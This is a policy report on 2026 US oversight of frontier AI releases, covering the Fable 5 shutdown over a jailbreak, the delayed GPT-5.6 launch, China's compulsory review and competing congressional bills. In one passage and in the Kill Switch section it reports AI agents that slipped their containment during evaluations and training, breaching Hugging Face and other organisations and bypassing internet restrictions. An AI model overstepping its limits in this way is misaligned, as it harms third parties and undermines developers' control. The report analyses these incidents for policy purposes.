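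Anthropic then tried Amazon's technique on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and at least eight other models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder.

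Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion. But the Cato Institute notes that the government justified the controls without any report of an expert evaluation, so outsiders have little evidence to weigh against Anthropic's account. If the account is right, the shutdown barely hindered attackers, because they could use models that were still on sale.

Officials also had grievances unrelated to the jailbreak. After the White House blocked the expansion of Glasswing in April, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government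 asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Administration officials also told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June executive order. But the order's testing procedure did not exist yet, and developers could decline it once it did. The complaint makes sense only if officials expected companies to treat a voluntary order as binding. The officials' worry about who could use Mythos was a good reason to review its list of users, but a poor one to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

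### How the two models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Some of Anthropic's Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. A developer couldn't test a model against the standard Lutnick described on X, where he wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

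The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Now that the model is back, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than the old safeguards did. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested the new safeguards and the ones Fable 5 had when the government forced it off the market, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

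Anthropic also made promises about later models. It will give the government early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, and will provide staff and computing power for the tests. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by four criteria:

1. How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
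2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How much work an attacker needs to do to use it.
4. How easily others could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the same question.

The harm from the shutdown is hard to estimate. Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but its older models stayed available, so most users lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model. Security teams probably lost more. Over 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The episode also created work for other companies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers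 and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check AI users' nationality.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models in late June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Quartz (2026) puts the number of partners at 20. According to The Information, Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

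The limited preview began on 26 June and the public got the models on 9 July, so everyone outside the approved group waited 13 days. The government may not have caused all of that delay. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said outside experts would continue to attack the model's safeguards during the preview, so the company might have taken some of that time anyway. But OpenAI also objected that this kind of government process "keeps the best tools from users" and said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

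The government cited security concerns but did not publish a specific finding about GPT-5.6. CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Nextgov couldn't establish whether OpenAI had altered the models themselves (*OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026). Outsiders can't judge whether those 13 days made the models safer without knowing what the reviewers found or what OpenAI changed.

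A rough estimate of OpenAI's loss is $200 million, based on 13 days of gross profit at the rate the company earned it while GPT-5 was its leading model. The actual loss could be smaller because OpenAI kept selling older models throughout the preview, or larger because the company had grown since 2025.

Altman was milder about the review once it was over. He said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly. This one was quick, but OpenAI was the only developer in a position to understand it, and the company didn't explain it to anyone else.

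### Secret rules and public promises

The executive order had given officials until the start of August to write a permanent procedure. Hess (2026) reported on 29 July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, that they had nearly finished, but that it was still unclear which models the procedure would cover or whether taking part would really be voluntary. A week later, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, the White House was saying it would keep the framework secret. The administration had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

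De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that officials should review frontier models for security and keep some details of their tests classified. But she points out that the government has long published thresholds for other sensitive technologies, such as key lengths for encryption, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, while its methods of assessment stayed secret. AI has no equally good measure, and De Mooy concedes that thresholds based on computing power have weaknesses. Officials could still publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, how long it may take and what happens when the time runs out, without helping anyone cheat on the tests.

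She also objects to the list of approved users. Roughly 100 organisations had access in August, and the government had not published how it chose them. A security company left off the list can't find out why, and it has to defend its customers with weaker tools than its competitors have.

By then the most serious incidents involved models that had escaped their developers' control during testing. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training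 run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot.

Approval at public release would not have caught any of these incidents, because they happened during the developers' own tests and training runs. An agency could have been reviewing the application for one model while another, still in development, was attacking an outside network. Preventing such incidents requires rules about how developers contain models during development, whether or not they release them.

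The administration responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now wants officials to use for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes the first two of its four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models during training and deployment, partly to stop them hacking into other systems, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor and a board committee would provide the other two layers.

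Unlike a release licence, the accord therefore covers the stage at which the summer's incidents happened, but it depends on the companies' goodwill. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 4 October he set up a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who publicly called Amodei "a liar" during the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models.

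On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they don't give the auditor or the government any power over a release.

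### Whether developers now need permission

Dean Ball called the June order a de facto licensing regime as soon as Trump signed it. After the Fable 5 shutdown, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that frontier developers "do need an explicit green light from the government now". The Cato Institute calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and expects companies that decline the tests to face retaliation.

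The White House denies that it approves model releases. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a green light for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Legally, OpenAI could have refused the request. But the request came less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still offline, so OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that it had a choice.

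GPT-5.6 was therefore a case of de facto approval, whereas Fable 5 was subject to an explicit licensing requirement. While Lutnick's letter was in force, Anthropic formally needed a licence for foreign users and faced criminal penalties for ignoring the requirement. However, the requirement rested on export law and applied to one company.

Cato's prediction of retaliation against companies that decline tests doesn't fit the Fable 5 case well, because Anthropic says it didn't decline them. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody objected. Another person told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Officials haven't confirmed either account.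 If the Axios account alone is true, developers can't rely on the government's silence or on taking part in tests to protect them from a later ban. A licence would at least give them a government decision to cite.

There is less evidence about what has happened since July. Anthropic has promised early access to its most important models, and Altman spoke as though OpenAI expected another review. But because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how many later models went through it or whether a developer ever waited for an answer. The accord suggests a move towards companies checking themselves instead. Ball and Cato are right about what happened to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, but two companies' experience over four weeks doesn't show that every frontier release now needs permission.

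### Improvised control compared with a statute

On 26 May, while Trump was still refusing to sign even a voluntary order, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. Lutnick sent his letter 17 days later. By then Trump had signed the order, but its framework was still two months away.

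Ball makes a similar point by imagining a country with no FDA. Its government tells drug companies that safety testing is voluntary, then bans a valuable cancer drug indefinitely because a few patients are hospitalized. The real FDA can refuse a drug only on grounds that Congress has listed, and it must give reasons and allow appeals. Ball still doesn't want an FDA for AI, but these limits and procedures compare well with what happened in June.

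| | FDA refusal of a drug | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Grounds listed in law | None published | None published |
| Reasons given | Detailed and written | A feared use, without specifics | General security concerns |
| Way to reverse the decision | Resubmission, appeal or the courts | Almost daily talks with officials | Talks with officials |
| Time taken | Usually six to ten months for the first review | 19 days | 13 days |

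The improvised approach looks better in the last row, because officials settled both cases in less than three weeks, much faster than the FDA reviews a drug. A fixed 30-day review would also have kept GPT-5.6 from the public for longer than the talks did. But the delays that hurt a developer most are open-ended and don't apply to its competitors. A developer can plan around 30 days, but on 12 June nobody could tell Anthropic whether the ban would last a week or a year, and its competitors went on selling their models.

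Even writers who oppose FDA-style approval thought the shutdown was worse. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* compares the shutdown to the FDA suddenly ordering everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why. Cato considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but says the informal version is "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". These critics can't easily use the episodes as evidence against a statute with deadlines, stated reasons and appeals, because they say those were missing.

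Congress had trouble getting basic facts. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had judged every model by the same standard, and what Anthropic must do to have the restriction lifted. A licensing law would normally settle the last two questions before anyone applied.

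The legal basis was doubtful as well. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export law that the department had apparently never used. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a request to a model on an American server. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that no statute authorised the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

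Rasser concludes that Congress should create an agency to review frontier models. Opponents fear that companies would capture such an agency, but he argues that capture happened without one, because officials acted on one company's claims before anyone independent had checked them. Amazon was unlikely to be trying to hurt Anthropic, since it had a stake in Anthropic's success, but the next company to call the Treasury about a flaw in another company's model could be a direct competitor.

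All this supports having a procedure for problems found after release more than it supports requiring approval before release. Fable 5 had been through government testing, and an agency with a formal veto would probably have let it through too. The jailbreak came to light afterwards, and officials then needed both a way to judge a new report and a milder response than withdrawal. Under drug law, the health secretary can immediately suspend an approved drug that is an imminent hazard, but must then promptly notify the company and offer it a fast hearing. Congress could write a similar rule for AI without requiring a licence for every model.

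A licensing statute would not necessarily have prevented the shutdown either. Unless Congress also limited the export power, officials could approve a model through the new agency and ban foreigners from using it days later.

### China's compulsory review

Since 15 August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service that is offered to the public in mainland China and could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. Research and internal company use are exempt.

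The company first assesses its own service, or hires someone to do so, and files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If provincial officials are satisfied, they pass the file to the central office, which makes the final decision. A technical standard published in February 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5 percent of those it should, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

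On paper, China's filing requirement is less than a licence. The Interim Measures borrow their filing procedure from older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Officials then have 30 working days to accept a complete filing. But the regulator developed a separate, more demanding process for generative AI, and companies generally wait for it to finish before they launch. China is therefore a better example of a filing requirement turning into approval than anything in the American record so far.

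China's regulator announced that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. Compulsory review hasn't stopped Chinese companies from releasing chatbots. However, the public lists include only services that passed, so they don't show how many applicants failed, gave up or never applied. Good figures on waiting times are also scarce. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the rules took effect, although it had first shown the product in March. But an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for reasons the company didn't understand, and that the process took months.

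The Chinese tests are also easier to run than the ones American supporters of approval have in mind. An official can read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it is acceptable, but finding out whether a model can break into a defended network takes much more work. So China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services, but not that it can tell which of them could help someone attack a power grid. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes threats to the political system. This gives some support to people who fear that a licensing agency would control what models may say, though China censored books, films and websites long before it had chatbots to review.

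## Other designs for oversight, and the bills before Congress

Most alternatives to an FDA-style licence keep outside testing, or a power to stop a dangerous release, but do not make developers wait for permission. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several such alternatives, as well as bills that would require approval.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Entity-based regulation applies to a company and its practices, not to each model it releases. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House, suggests covering any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already regulates insurers and financial firms this way, because risky products in those industries change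 quickly.

A regulator could examine how a company tests its models, protects its research secrets and watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. The company could then release a new model without filing an application, which would address the complaint about delay. The regulator could also look at work that never reaches the public.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw much of their case against regulating by model from California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They think o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below that threshold, even though it beat many frontier models at programming.

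Counting the operations is also hard, because regulators would have to decide whether to include the computing power used to produce artificial training data or spent on failed training runs, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A company near the limit would have a reason to count in whatever way kept it below.

Research spending is probably easier to count, though a company like Google would have to separate its AI research from everything else it does. The main weakness, which every exemption for small companies shares, is that a dangerous model could come from a company below the limit or from someone who stole it.

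Regulating companies can also be much stricter than regulating models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would still need federal approval before release. Politicians could use a charter to close a whole company, whereas a model licence lets officials hold up one product. So entity-based regulation does little by itself to prevent political abuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't say how strict the rules for covered companies should be.

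### Private auditors with a government licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, partly in work with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, has proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and any that failed to deliver the outcome would lose its licence.

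A similar idea reached Congress in July 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that relies on independent verification organisations. These are private auditors that the government licenses to check AI developers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor would send a new under secretary of commerce a plan describing how it would run tests, prescribe corrections and keep its methods up to date. The under secretary could license the auditor only after finding the plan adequate and the auditor independent of the AI industry.

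The auditor would then judge whether a developer's precautions reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh that risk. This test is closer to the FDA's standard than a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities is. It would also require the auditor, a private firm, to estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which has ties to Ball, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Auditors could revise their tests faster than a federal agency can revise a regulation, and could pay the salaries that skilled testers expect. The largest labs would presumably bear most of the cost.

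The usual objection is that the companies being checked pay for the checks. The bill also requires a yearly audit, in which neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay the fee. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage bonds they were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to bonds that later collapsed. If only five labs need an auditor, an auditor that offends one of them could lose a fifth of its market.

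The bill's rule for revoking licences creates the opposite incentive. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. The auditor's safest course is therefore to report every doubt and recommend a long list of corrections. An FDA reviewer has a similar incentive. If only two or three auditors qualified and every lab needed one of them to sign off before a launch, the auditors would become gatekeepers themselves. The July bill avoids most of this problem by letting the developer decide whether to release a model.

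Industry groups worry instead about trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association, saying that the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the bill could put those secrets at risk.

Many safety groups support private audits but don't want auditors or companies to choose the standard. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The July bill lets each auditor propose its own benchmarks, subject to the under secretary's approval.

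Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by having the government assign each lab an auditor and pay the auditors from a levy on all labs. Labs could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor. But auditors would also stop competing for clients, and Hadfield's design relies on that competition to improve auditing methods.

### A regulator run by the industry

American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

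An equivalent for AI could hire engineers who understand the newest models and change its tests without a year of federal paperwork. A president could not order it to punish a company, so it is probably the best answer to the fear of political abuse.

The weakness is that members may protect one another. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police Nasdaq dealers who kept their profit margins artificially wide. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. A body for frontier AI might have five members, and they could agree on weak rules for themselves or on expensive rules that keep out new competitors.

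Neither the September White House accord nor the limits Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in November would create a body that can expel a lab, or an agency that can overrule the labs' decisions.

### A security agency with a deadline

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, under the bill a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it or releasing it again after a substantial change. The developer would also hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

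The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish in time. This resembles drug approval in that the developer has to wait, but the wait has a fixed end and the agency can object only to a few dangers. The bill doesn't ask officials to decide whether a model is useful or gives good legal advice, which limits how far a cautious agency could restrict what people choose to use.

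It offers less protection against political abuse. An intelligence agency would run the reviews, and much of its evidence would presumably be classified, so a developer might find it hard to show that a recommendation was unreasonable.

Gottheimer says that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its markup of OpenAI's June plan, also argues for government testing, saying that with only about five frontier labs, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. But it adds that compulsory testing is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

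Deadlines can also be extended in practice. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign takeovers for security risks in two stages of up to 45 days each. When it needs longer, companies often withdraw their filing and resubmit it because they would rather wait than be refused. An AI developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the NSA might restart the 30-day period the same way.

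### The proposals side by side

Three other proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House had released the SAFE AI Act the day before, and it is still a discussion draft. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had not published the bill's text. Obernolte has not formally joined her revision.

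*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares these three. The table combines that comparison with MeriTalk's account, the text of the July FRONTIER Act and news reports on two other drafts. A dash marks a point that these sources don't settle.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who tests | Time limit | If the review is late | Who can block a release, and why |
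|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Covered foundation models, new or substantially changed | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release | The NSA, until the developer carries out its recommendations on cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Independent verification organisations | – | – | The government, by withholding approval |
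| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company | Government evaluators working inside the company | – | – | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | In the July text, models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on large companies | Independent verification organisations | None before release in the July text | The developer doesn't have to wait in the July text | In the July text, the commerce secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk"; the revision also has a power to block |
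| Senate negotiators' draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Still in dispute | – | – | The government, for certain models it judges unsafe |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | – | – | – | The release goes ahead unless a judge stops it | A federal judge, for risks above set levels of damage or casualties |

Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR as a full licensing regime. How closely it resembles the FDA depends heavily on the two blank cells in its row. With a 30-day limit and automatic release afterward, it would be only slightly stricter than Gottheimer's bill. Without a limit, a shortage of auditors could hold a model back indefinitely, and the developer would be waiting for a private firm as well as an agency.

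They also say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That description fits the case of GPT-5.6, but a bill requiring approval for every release would still be a large change.

In 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory approval for advanced AI. Under their bill, companies couldn't sell an advanced system until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the fine for disobeying at $1 million a day or more.

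The Hawley–Blumenthal text, reproduced by Congress.wiki, also directs officials to use the test results to recommend permanent standards and "licensing requirements". People who fear that testing leads to licensing can cite this clause, though the senators were open about this plan from the start.

### What deadlines and default release give up

A 60-day review would last nearly half as long as the 18 weeks GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's leading model. Using the figures from the earlier four-week illustration, with one model in a hundred severely flawed, a 30-day review would break even if the disaster it prevented would have cost about $175 billion. A 60-day review would break even at about $347 billion.

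Letting a developer release a model when the government misses its deadline reduces the benefit of the review without shortening the wait. If the NSA missed the deadline in half its reviews, and did so no more often for flawed models than for safe ones, the break-even harm would double again to almost $700 billion. The NSA might well miss the deadline more often for flawed models, because a worrying result would lead reviewers to run more tests.

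In return, the developer can plan for the wait, and an understaffed agency can't build up a backlog like the FDA's before 1992.

Both developers and officials could manipulate the deadline. A developer might send reviewers far too many documents, hoping they won't finish in time. Congress could deal with this by letting the agency ask a judge for more time when it has found a specific danger, so that a serious warning on day 59 wouldn't lapse. Officials could declare the documents incomplete so that the 30 days never start. A law could deal with that by giving them a few days to list whatever is missing.

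### What narrow scope gives up

In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act say they tied its coverage to research spending so that smaller innovators can build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". The bill sets two tiers based on what a company and its affiliates have earned and spent over the past 36 months.

| | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
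|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed auditor |

These limits spare nearly all start-ups the cost of compliance, but they leave gaps. The rules cover only companies that meet both tests, so a lab that spent $12 billion on models and sold nothing would fall outside both tiers, though it might be building a powerful model for its own use.

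Officials could raise the limits by regulation but not lower them. That makes sense if lawmakers mainly fear that the rules will come to cover small companies as computing gets cheaper. But if a small company learned to build a dangerous model cheaply, Congress would have to pass another law to regulate it.

The bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from one of a few causes, including weapons help that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would not count. People who worry that an agency would end up policing ordinary advice would see this exclusion as a strength.

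The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a narrow definition can leave out the event that prompted the bill. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to other parties. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

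The bill otherwise avoids delay, because officials would act only after something had gone wrong. Defying an emergency order would bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with the ordinary maximum of $2 million. OpenAI's gross profit was about $16 million a day while GPT-5 was its leading model, so only the emergency fine could outweigh the reward for disobeying, at least at 2025 levels.

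### What court review gives up

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, under which only a federal judge could halt a model. This would be strong protection against political abuse, because an official who disliked a company would have to bring evidence to a judge the president can't dismiss, and the company could answer it. The requirement also resembles the procedure that the Supreme Court required for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*.

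Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft would put Anthropic's business interests first and arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. It is unclear how much power the government would lose, because officials took Fable 5 offline in June under an export law that may not have allowed it. Still, a judge might need days or weeks to hear technical witnesses. If a developer has already published a model's weights, thousands of people could copy them in that time, and an order would come too late.

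Thresholds based on fixed levels of damage or casualties are also hard to apply. Officials would have to show how large a disaster might be before it happened, and tests of AI models rarely support such an estimate.

Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would change the draft. In the company's June framework, requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy had been only one of several options.

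The Senate negotiators' draft would involve the court later, after the government has blocked a model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would let the government block certain models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The model would presumably stay off the market during the case. That would protect the public however long the court took, but the developer would bear the cost of the delay even if it won.

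Congress could divide the risk more evenly by letting officials stop a release for a week or two and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. A developer could survive a mistaken hold that short, and officials would have time to act before anyone copied the weights.

### Rules for models still inside the lab

The SAFE AI draft would have government evaluators test models both before a company uses them internally and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They rank SAFE as the strongest of the three bills they compare, although a different bill has the full licensing system.

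Dario Amodei's outline for a law, published on 30 November, has a similar aim. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he would let the government block models that failed safety tests, a firmer position than the one in Anthropic's leaked draft. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

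That wait would mainly affect the lab. Customers could in principle buy the new model during those months while the lab held off using it for research, so patients and security teams wouldn't lose access to it, though the model after that would reach them later. Inspectors would also need to see what the lab's own engineers were doing, which is presumably one reason Amodei wants outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

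Opponents of approval who fear an intrusive state may like this less than a test at release, but it does address accidents during development. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how well AI systems develop later ones, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

SAFE would also hold developers liable when a model takes unintended actions against third parties. Liability doesn't delay a model's release or restrict anyone's choice of model, and it compensates people who never agreed to the risk. But it works only up to the amount a company can pay. An epidemic could cost far more than any AI lab is worth, and a lawsuit could not compensate the people it killed.

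The draft's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other rules would not take effect for 18 months. If OpenAI kept replacing its leading model every 18 weeks, it would release four more in that time. The July FRONTIER Act would give officials only 180 days to write many of its main regulations while keeping the usual requirement for public comment. Reviews and comment alone can take longer than that. Even a law passed quickly could therefore leave officials improvising for a year or more.

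### State laws and the next Congress

A federal limit on delay might not bind the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft it was based on the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. Trahan's revision would keep any state law that is more protective. Hashim and colleagues say none of the three bills they compare would override stronger state laws.

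That satisfies safety groups but brings back the objection about delay. A developer might clear a federal review in 30 days and then have to wait for a stricter one in California. Lawmakers who want both a firm deadline and strong state laws would have to decide whether states may hold up a release or only add requirements that don't delay it.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on his bill in November and a possible floor vote in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Under the Senate's usual rules, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. If every member voted, overriding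 a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has objected to anything that could hold the industry back. But he has signed an order on frontier models, and his administration has taken two of them offline. He might accept a narrow security review with a deadline more readily than MONITOR, because the review has a Republican sponsor and builds on procedures his officials wrote. Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive a much stricter bill in January. It would suspend advanced AI work until regulators had set safety requirements and ban superintelligence permanently, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.
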